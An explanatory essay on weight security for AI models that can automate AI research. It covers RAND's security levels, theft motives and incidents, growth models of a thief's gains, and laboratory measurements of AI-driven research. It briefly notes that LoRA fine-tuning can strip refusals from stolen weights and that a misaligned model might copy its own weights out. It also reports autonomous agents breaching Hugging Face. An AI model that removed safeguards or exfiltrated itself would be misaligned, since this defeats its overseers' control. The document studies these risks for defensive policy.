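# Whether AI models that can automate AI research should get the strongest protection against theft

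## Model weights, levels of security and two kinds of gain from theft

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them until the model's output is useful. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, contains billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. The companies that build the most capable models therefore guard the weights closely, and several have published policies that call for stronger protection as models become more capable.

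People disagree about how strong the protection should be and when it should start. A stolen model usually loses value as newer models overtake it. A research-automating model, one that can do most or all of the work of human AI researchers and engineers, might be an exception, because the thief could use it to build a better model, and then use that model to build a better one still. If so, there is a case for developers adopting their strongest security once a model can automate AI research. That case depends on who would steal the weights, what it takes to stop them, and how much a stolen copy is still worth a year later.

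### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is a common reference on the subject. It concentrates on weights rather than code or training data because the weights are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of processor-years to train and reportedly cost $78 million; Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. To run stolen weights, a thief also needs processors and the model's architecture, which is the layout of its network. The architecture is a small piece of information that the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

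The figure of half a cent is right for a thief who wants a few dangerous answers, but too low for one who wants thousands of copies of the model doing research around the clock, because that takes a data centre.

Theft also removes most of the developer's control. The company's servers screen requests and its staff close suspicious accounts, but these safeguards stop mattering once the thief runs the model on other machines, as Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, explains in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, but this behavior is stored in the weights, and fine-tuning (a short round of further training on a small set of examples) can overwrite it. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gives the example of LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added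 numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. It can remove the refusals and keep the model's general ability.

The same paper also argues that trained-in safeguards would have to withstand all future methods of fine-tuning to make a theft harmless, which is a demanding standard. Even if a developer found safety training that withstood every known method, the thief would still have the copy when somebody invented a new one, and the developer cannot update a stolen copy.

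### Five levels of security

RAND's scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to a class of attacker. To build it, Nevo and his co-authors interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to obtain model weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. They then assigned each level the security measures needed against its class of attacker.

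| Level | What it should stop | Typical attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professional attacks | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers only, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
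| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount over a hundred such operations a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; processors that shield weights in use; four layers |
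| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations to which the strongest states give priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, formally verified hardware; eight layers |

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 varied widely. They ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would stop everybody to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and in 2024 it judged the level "currently not possible". It expected that some of the measures would take years and that achieving SL5 would require help from the national security community.

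The upper levels also slow down the developer's own work, which is why nobody applies them to every model. Some of RAND's experts wanted the number of people with access to the weights cut to the low tens; others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. In the interview, Nevo illustrates the first group's concern with a calculation. If fifty employees can copy the weights and the company is 98 per cent sure of each, the chance that all fifty stay honest is 0.98 to the power of fifty, or a little over a third. But researchers without access to a model have trouble improving it, and a company that restricts access too early loses ground to its competitors, so it needs some rule for when to start.

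### The public record of theft

RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

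The closest case since then is that of Fireworks AI, which hosts and runs models for some 10,000 customers. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), intruders with internal Fireworks credentials got into customer accounts in early October 2026, and the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of them. 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's bulletin, specifies that the weights of unfinished models were affected. Later that month, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. The affected models were customers' unfinished ones, far short of a leading laboratory's best system, and the intruders may not have taken a usable copy.

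Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the group behind the first breach as financially motivated and reports that Fireworks counts both breaches among a wave of attacks known as LLMJacking. In these attacks, criminals steal the credentials that give a company access to a language model and resell that access, so any weights they obtain are a by-product. The victim is left with the bill, which at some organisations passed $100,000 in a day.

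In another large breach, in July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. No theft of weights was reported. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports access to internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with the public models.

We can learn little from this about states. Copying a file leaves the original where it was, and many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks known to them never became public. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to a Russian espionage group. The attackers put a backdoor into a software update that 18,000 organisations installed, chose more than 200 of these for closer attention, and had access for about fourteen months before anyone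 caught them. We would expect a public record with no state thefts of weights if no state had stolen any, but also if a state had stolen them without being caught.

### Motives, and how they age

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post marked as hastily written, Banerjee considers the possible reasons for theft and finds most of them weak. Selling access to the stolen model is poor business, because the original developer has more processors and lower costs and can undercut the thief. Another state might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but probably not if models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind. A thief could learn the model's architecture from the weights, but little else about how it was made unless the company trained it on its own internal documents. The techniques themselves, or algorithmic insights, are a separate target. An activist might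 publish the weights on principle, but a state would probably avoid this, since the developer can train a secret trigger phrase into a model and use it to recognise the copy. Banerjee also lists the possibility that a misaligned model copies itself out, in which case there is no outside thief with a motive to assess.

The remaining motives are misuse and research. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether the next generation of models makes a stolen one worthless. Nevo answered that it depends on the purpose. If a model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so after its developer has released a better one. The misuse motive does not weaken as newer models appear, in the way the commercial ones do, but it does not grow either, and the theft stops making a difference once freely available models can give the same help.

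Nevo conceded that ageing matters in competition between countries but thought that a theft might still bring "years of advantage". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, likewise holds that theft could erase years of technological lead and make races between countries worse. Neither source explains how it arrived at years, which is hard to reconcile with Banerjee's couple of months. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the stolen one, a thief who only uses the copy to answer questions gains months at most. Gaining years would require either a much wider gap between secret and public models or a stolen model that speeds up the thief's later progress.

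The one strong motive for theft that Banerjee gives is of this second kind. Suppose a company has an unreleased model that makes its AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that steals the model could speed up its own research by the same factor, and might overtake countries that were ahead of it. This example overstates the gain somewhat, because the factor of five depends on the company's staff and processors, and a thief with fewer of either would get less. This use still differs from all the others because the stolen model helps to produce its own replacement.

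### Gains that fade and gains that compound

A household that steals two dozen fertilised eggs from a neighbour can eat them or hatch them. If it eats them, it is two dozen eggs better off than it would have been without the theft, and that gain never grows. If it hatches them, the hens lay more eggs, some of which become hens, and the gain grows each season.

Eating the stolen eggs gives the thief a *fading gain*, an advantage that levels off. Hatching them gives a *compounding gain*, which keeps growing because each improvement speeds up the next. Both gains are measured against where the thief would have been without the theft. The neighbour still has a flock, quite possibly a bigger one, so a thief with a compounding gain may not overtake the neighbour.

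A flock of hens stops growing when it runs out of feed or space. AI research is similarly limited by the supply of processors and by the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A stolen model that automates research would be useful to a thief, but whether the gain would compound is therefore an open question, which growth models express in equations.

### What makes a threshold critical

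Developers' safety policies contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. A threshold might be called critical for weight security because models reach it before any other that calls for strong protection. Models could easily become skilled at breaking into computer systems before they can automate research, and the hacking threshold would then be critical in this sense. "Critical" could also describe the ability that needs the most protection, because theft of a model with that ability would do the greatest harm. This second meaning is of little help to a developer deciding when to act, since a still more capable model would usually need even more protection.

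A more useful sense of *critical threshold*, and the one used from here on, is the capability threshold at which the value of better weight security rises most. The strongest protection should therefore be tied to it. As models become more capable, there may be a point at which the same increase in security suddenly becomes much more valuable. That value is roughly the reduction in the chance of theft multiplied by the harm a theft would cause. In an invented example, moving from SL3 to SL5 cuts the chance that a state steals a given model from 50 to 10 per cent. If the theft would cause one unit of harm, the move is worth 0.4 units. If stealing the next model would cause ten units, the same move is worth 4.

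How much security a model needs depends on who is likely to steal it. A model that could guide an amateur through making a known poison mainly needs to be kept from amateurs and terrorist groups, whom SL3 should already stop. A state with its own weapons laboratories would learn little from it, so moving from SL3 to SL5 adds little. For a model that can automate AI research, the main concern is theft by states, which have the processors to use it on a large scale, so most of the value comes from SL4 and SL5. An ability can therefore be dangerous and arrive early without justifying SL5.

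### One theft or many

If the gains from theft fade, a thief who wants to keep up has to steal each new generation of models. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of stealing all of four successive generations is 0.3 to the fourth power, or less than 1 per cent. The same security protects much less well if gains compound, because one copy is then enough and the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 76 per cent.

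The independence assumption makes the defender's position look better than it is in the first case, because an intruder who stays hidden for fourteen months, as in the SolarWinds operation, does not start afresh with each model. Banerjee, however, argues that a company that discovers a theft will tighten its security, so the attacker may get only "one chance", though he adds that many chances would be no surprise either. Discovering a theft afterwards helps the defender a lot if the thief has to come back, but much less if the first copy was all the thief needed.

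The value of delaying a theft also depends on the kind of gain. Under fading gains, a thief who is held off for a year gets a model that is a year out of date and may be hardly better than what anyone can download. Under compounding gains, the delay still helps because the thief's growth starts later, but the weights remain worth stealing. A company can protect an ordinary model less strictly once equally good ones are public, but a research-automating model stays valuable to a thief for as long as it would speed up the thief's own research. Its backups and retired versions therefore need the same protection as the copy in service.

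## A growth model of a thief with an automated researcher

Whether a thief's gain fades or compounds depends on how much more research a better model can do and on how quickly the easy ideas run out. Economists have an equation that contains both. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe growth in productivity, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software among other fields. For AI research it is:

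dA/dt = d·L^λ·A^(1−β)

- A is the quality of a developer's AI software, meaning everything that makes its models better apart from additional processors. A doubles when the same processors can run twice as many copies of a model, or when an improvement helps research as much as that would.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A improves.
- L is research labour, both human researchers and AI models that do the same work.
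- d is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.6 they make only about one and a half times as much, because they duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, going from A = 2 to A = 4 takes a fixed team twice as long as going from 1 to 2.

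The returns parameter, r, is λ divided by β. It is roughly the number of times A doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. A high r means that extra research is productive compared with how fast ideas run out.

### What a theft adds

If a stolen model multiplies the thief's research labour by m, the right-hand side of the equation grows by a factor of m^λ. The thief then follows the same path as before, but m^λ times as fast. With m = 5 and λ = 0.5, the thief makes about 2.2 years of progress in a year. At this λ, Banerjee's fivefold speed-up would need 25 times the labour.

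If the thief uses the stolen model as it is and never replaces it with a better one, L stays fixed and the equation has a simple solution:

A^β = (starting A)^β + β·d·L^λ·t

After enough time t, the starting value hardly matters, and A is proportional to L^(λ/β). Multiplying L by m therefore multiplies A by m^(λ/β), which is m^r. At m = 5 and r = 0.8, the thief ends up 3.6 times ahead of its no-theft path and stays there, so theft gives it a fading gain in growth rate.

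If the thief instead uses the model to build its replacements, research labour grows in step with A, so that L = A without the theft and L = m·A with it. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = d·m^λ·A^(1−(β−λ))

This equation has the same form as before, with β − λ in place of β. If r is below 1, the long-run gain is therefore m^(λ/(β−λ)), which equals m^(r/(1−r)). If r is 1, the thief grows exponentially, at a rate permanently m^λ times higher than without the theft, so the gap keeps widening. If r is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises, and the equation has A reaching infinity at a finite date, which the theft makes earlier.

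The table illustrates the model with invented values of m = 5, β = 1, d = 1 a year and a starting A of 1. Each gain is the thief's A divided by what it would have been without the theft.

| r | Long-run gain, fixed workforce | Gain after two years, improving workforce | Long-run gain, improving workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 16 | 625 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 76 | about 2 million |
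| 1 | 5 | about 3,000 | widens without end |
| 1.2 | 6.9 | infinite | infinity after 0.7 years instead of 5 |

In the row for r = 0.8, A^0.2 rises from 1 to 1.4 in two years without the theft and to 2.45 with it. Raising both to the fifth power gives an A of 5.4 without the theft and 88 with it, a 16-fold gain.

The equation stops being realistic long before it reaches infinity, because processors and electricity would run short and there is presumably some limit to how good software can get on a given machine. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) account for the software limit by letting r fall to zero as software approaches a ceiling. They put the ceiling between a million and ten thousand trillion times the efficiency of the first models that can automate AI research, and admit that this involves a lot of guesswork.

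The gain at r = 0.9 counts as fading, but it doesn't level off until it reaches about two million. At r = 0.8, the gain after ten years is 157, still only a quarter of its final value. Over the few years that matter when a developer chooses its security, a fading gain with r near 1 can be very large and hard to distinguish from a compounding one. A developer who could prove that r was 0.9 would still have a strong reason to protect the weights.

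These factors represent a fairly short period of progress because AI software already improves fast. Davidson and Houlden assume that it has recently doubled about every three months. At that pace, a gain of 16, or four doublings, takes about a year, and a gain of 2.6 takes about four months. Theft could therefore save a thief months or years, depending on r, so these numbers are compatible with both sides of the earlier disagreement.

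All of this assumes that the multiplier m lasts, so that every improvement the thief makes comes on top of the stolen model's advantage. That is plausible if the thief would otherwise have had only a much weaker model and builds each new one from the stolen one. It overstates the thief's gain if the thief would soon have had an equally good model anyway. The theft is then better described as a head start, in which A jumps from 1 to 5 and the thief carries on with the labour it would have had at that level. In this version the gain at r = 0.8 is 3.3 after two years instead of 16, and for any r below 1 it eventually shrinks to nothing. At r = 1 the thief stays exactly five times ahead of its no-theft path. At r = 1.2, A becomes infinite after 3.6 years instead of 5. The dividing line is still r = 1, but the damage is much smaller on both sides.

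### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before a model can automate research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises estimates for several fields by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The median estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

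In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) start from these figures. They reason that training efficiency leaves out some progress, such as better use of a trained model, and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. Holding the number of processors fixed lowers this to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance that software alone would produce accelerating progress at between 30 and 60 per cent.

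Davidson and Houlden make the same kind of adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, with easy ideas of their own to find | 1.7 |
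| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its ceiling | 1.2 |

They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the final figure, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates at first. Their simulations also include an initial jump in speed when automation arrives. They suppose that each human researcher is replaced by 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times the labour, but they expect software progress to be only about 8 times as fast, within a range of 2 to 32. More than three years of AI progress happen in under one year in about 60 per cent of their simulations, and more than ten years of progress in about 20 per cent.

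The starting figure of 1.4 is the only one in the table that comes from a statistical estimate of r, and even that uses the number of people writing relevant papers as a stand-in for research effort. The other steps are judgements, some with data behind them. They nearly triple r and then cut it by more than two-thirds, so it is partly luck that the result is so close to 1. We can't tell from these estimates whether r is above or below 1. With m = 5, the thief's formula gives a long-run gain of about 3 at the low end of the range (r = 0.4) and an explosion at the high end (r = 3.6).

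Some arguments for fast progress skip this problem by picking a value. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) assumes that research capability improves at a rate proportional to itself, which is r = 1 in the notation used here and produces exponential growth. Lermen describes this growth as the result of "conservative assumptions", but acknowledges that the model leaves out diminishing returns to ideas and shortages of hardware and data. These would push r below 1, so the assumption is less conservative than it sounds.

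Progress could be fast even if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which could be enough for a thief.

### Whether scarce processors stop the loop

AI research requires both ideas and processors to test them on. A stolen model supplies only the ideas. If testing limits the pace of research, a thief with thousands of automated researchers would mostly accumulate untested ideas.

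Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) estimates that at a typical laboratory, computing power grows about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. It gives computing power two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third. The return to both inputs together is then a little under 1. But in a loop driven by software alone, only labour grows, so the effective r is a third of that, or about 0.3. With m = 5, the thief's long-run gain would be little more than twofold.

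Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate by only a quarter for the same reason. A cut of two-thirds would lower their final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.5, so the size of this cut determines the answer. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the training run of a leading model. Those runs have grown along with the supply of processors, so laboratories cannot run more of these experiments than before. If so, recent progress did not come from a growing number of big experiments, and a halt in the growth of the processor supply would slow progress less.

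The dispute depends mathematically on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other in research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what an explosion requires at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and the condition is the familiar one, r above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's share of research must exceed 1, so with a share of one-third, r would have to be above 3. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. Fixed computing power then caps research effort however much artificial labour is added, and progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly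 implausible.

They then estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so the amount each company used per employee shows how readily it replaced one with the other. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. But if research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, the same data give a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

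The data are too limited to determine which version is right. The 27 observations each cover one company in one year, and the headcounts mix researchers with other staff. Whitfill and Wu also assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because they had this ratio only for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. The optimistic result is also less stable than they suggest. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculate the price of computing power differently.

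There is also reason to doubt the pessimistic result. If the number of large experiments never rose and labour could not make up for it, progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find, but it has been fairly steady. Larger machines may have prevented a slowdown by opening up new easy ideas, but it is hard to isolate this effect with the same data.

Eth and Davidson list several ways around a shortage of computing power. With more efficient software, an experiment of a given size needs less of it. Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop it once the result is clear, and work on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts. Whitfill and Wu reply to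 the point about efficiency that if the leading models grow as training gets more efficient, an experiment at the scale of those models takes up as large a share of the processors as before.

Training each new model also takes time, which probably delays the loop without stopping it. Suppose the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before. By Eth and Davidson's arithmetic, any number of runs would then fit into 20 months.

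Human labour can also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. A more efficient model gives the developer more AI labour from the same processors, while a more capable one reduces the share of tasks left to humans. Because the tasks are complementary, if only efficiency improved, the human tasks would eventually hold back the rest. A thief who steals a model that does 95 per cent of the work still needs skilled people for the remaining 5 per cent.

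The dispute matters most for security when the thief has little computing power. If computing power and labour are complements, a criminal group that steals a research-automating model can do almost no research with it, while a state can do about as much as its data centres allow.

### Where the loop stands now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take a different route. They argue that nobody knows the exact form in which humans, AI models and experiments combine, and that it may not be necessary to know. It is enough to measure how strongly each part of the loop responds to the part before it. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

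(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms)

The return to research is again r = λ/β, but it now applies to all research effort. In the thief's equation, research labour grew in proportion to A, which amounts to assuming that the other two numbers multiply to 1. The new model is more realistic because it also covers partial automation.

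They set the return to research at 1, since both the efficiency of algorithms and research effort have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and they estimate the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5, based on the index's past relationship with computing power. The remaining number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher on the index must make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

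For comparison, Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made research four times as productive over that interval, as Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent on average. The whole loop then has a strength of a little under 0.6, short of the 1 needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, which the average doesn't show.

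The conclusion is fragile. One of the estimates of algorithmic progress that the paper lists is tenfold a year. Using it instead of the threefold figure, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, which is below the observed 9 per cent. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better figures would have to come from the laboratories, but Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, find that none of them reports systematically on how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

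The three numbers can also change over time. Suppose a model's running cost is the sum of two processes and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress is fast until that process costs almost nothing, and then it depends on the other one. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps harvest apples but picks only the low-hanging fruit. A thief would get these easy gains too, even if the model's owner already had them, unless they were public knowledge. The thief's progress would then slow to the pace of its own people, and its gain from the AI would be large but no longer growing.

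### The victim's growth

The owner can also use the stolen model to develop its successor, usually with more processors than the thief has. If each advance speeds up the next, it does so for both, and the thief may fall further behind than it would if progress were slower.

In the head-start version of the model, suppose purely for illustration that r is 0.8 and the owner has five times the thief's research labour at any given level of software. Before the theft, the owner's software is at level 5 and the thief's is at level 1. The theft raises the thief's software to level 5.

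| | Thief's software after two years | Owner's lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 5.4 | 34 times |
| Theft | 18 | 10 times |

The owner and the thief are level on the day of the theft, but two years later the owner is ten times ahead. At r = 1.2, the owner reaches the point where the growth model goes to infinity after about half a year, while the thief takes 3.6 years with the theft and 5 without it. The objection is therefore right about who ends up ahead. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that even small gaps in skill between developers could turn into large gaps in power. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". That advantage would go to whoever has the better model and more processors, and a thief usually has at most the better model.

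Revenue would probably widen the gap further. Cunningham and colleagues include a second loop in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more processors. An owner can sell access to its model openly, but a thief who tried this would face the poor business prospects that Banerjee describes. A state can pay for data centres out of its budget, but it has to decide to spend the money.

The theft still does harm even if the thief falls behind. In the example, the thief's software is more than three times as good as it would have been without the theft. If the danger is that a state uses automated research to develop a new weapon, the state can be dangerous even while it is behind, because the danger depends on how capable its own models are. The harm is smaller if the concern is that the owner's country loses its lead, since that country is still ahead, though by 10 times instead of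 34.

The owner would also lose some of its advantage by pausing its research. Davidson and Houlden's forecasts assume that nobody pauses to understand what the automated researchers have produced, to check that it is safe or to assess the legal risk. An owner might well do all three while a thief does none. With five times the labour, the owner in the example could pause for about 17 of the 24 months before the thief caught up. If the thief had as many processors as the owner, any pause would put the thief ahead.

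## What laboratories have measured about AI speeding up AI research

In the growth model, a thief's gain depends on how much the stolen model adds to research labour, and on whether better models keep speeding up the work on still better ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 that bear on this. The figures cover three quantities that people often confuse:

- The *share of work automated* is how much of a laboratory's research AI does.
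- The *speed-up of the work* is how much more research each person gets done with AI than without it.
- The *speed-up of AI progress* is how much faster the models improve.

AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much. Suppose a project used to take a researcher ten days, and AI now does nine days' worth of it in an hour. The project takes little more than a day if the researcher can trust the result, but about nine days if checking it takes eight. Even faster work may hardly affect progress if researchers spend the time they save waiting for processors.

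Whether gains compound depends on how much AI speeds up progress and on how that speed-up changes from one generation of models to the next. According to Cunningham and Shetty, research by AI agents sustains itself if each generation, without human input, improves the next by more than the previous generation did. A model that doubles the pace of progress is well worth stealing, but the thief's gain eventually levels off if the model's successors do no more than double the pace.

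### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. By then more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use with no human involved.

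IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

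The same family of models therefore did the work, gathered the evidence and gave the ratings. If Claude overrates itself by the same amount every month, the level is too high but the rise is still real. The sample is also a problem because staff already relied heavily on Claude by July, so the tasks probably include some that nobody would have bothered to do without it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access to its systems and data as its employees have, which would let them check the ratings.

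The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent may also overstate the change in Claude's ability, because the index counts work that has crossed a threshold. If Claude needed slightly too much direction for AL4 on a quarter of the work in February, a small improvement by August could move all of that work from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time.

The index also does not measure how much AI speeds up research, and its published percentages are compatible with at least three different results. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of everyone's time and now takes none, research goes 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). If all work at AL3 or above used to take its published share of everyone's time and now takes none, research goes at least ten times as fast. If supervising the AI takes as long as doing the work did, research goes no faster.

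OpenAI's main claim, in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), is that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every working day of human labour, up from less than one before June. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also counts the hours agents spend on failed attempts the same as those they spend on successful ones.

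OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Because this counts only successes, agents completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length alone. These results are compatible with the claim about an intern, because the definition allows for human direction, but the agents are still far from doing most or all of a researcher's work.

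People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents manage without that guidance. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original papers' authors clearly rejected both papers the agents produced. The agents had misjudged what makes research publishable, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their study designs and failed to back out of dead ends properly. They also managed their resources badly and drifted from their instructions. Another run with a different model and different supporting software produced the same failures.

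Two papers is a small sample, and authors may be strict when judging a rival answer to their own question. The result still fits OpenAI's data. Agents do far better when somebody has already decided what to do. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that scores on this test rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

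### How much faster the work gets done

According to Anthropic figures reported by Fortune (2026), Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that the company adds to its codebase, and the company's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.

Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this implies for research as a whole, though he stresses that some of his colleagues disagree. Kwa (2026) starts from a simple formula:

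U = M^b

U is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises, M is the factor by which code output rises, and b is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. With M = 8 and b = 0.5, U is 2.8. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

The result hardly depends on how well coding can substitute for other research work. Kwa gets a U between 2.75 and 2.91 across most of the plausible range. If coding is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other work once coding gets faster, so only an enormous coding speed-up could have produced eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The result depends more on b, the share of researchers' time that coding took. The formula gives 1.9 if that share was 30 per cent and 4.3 if it was 70 per cent.

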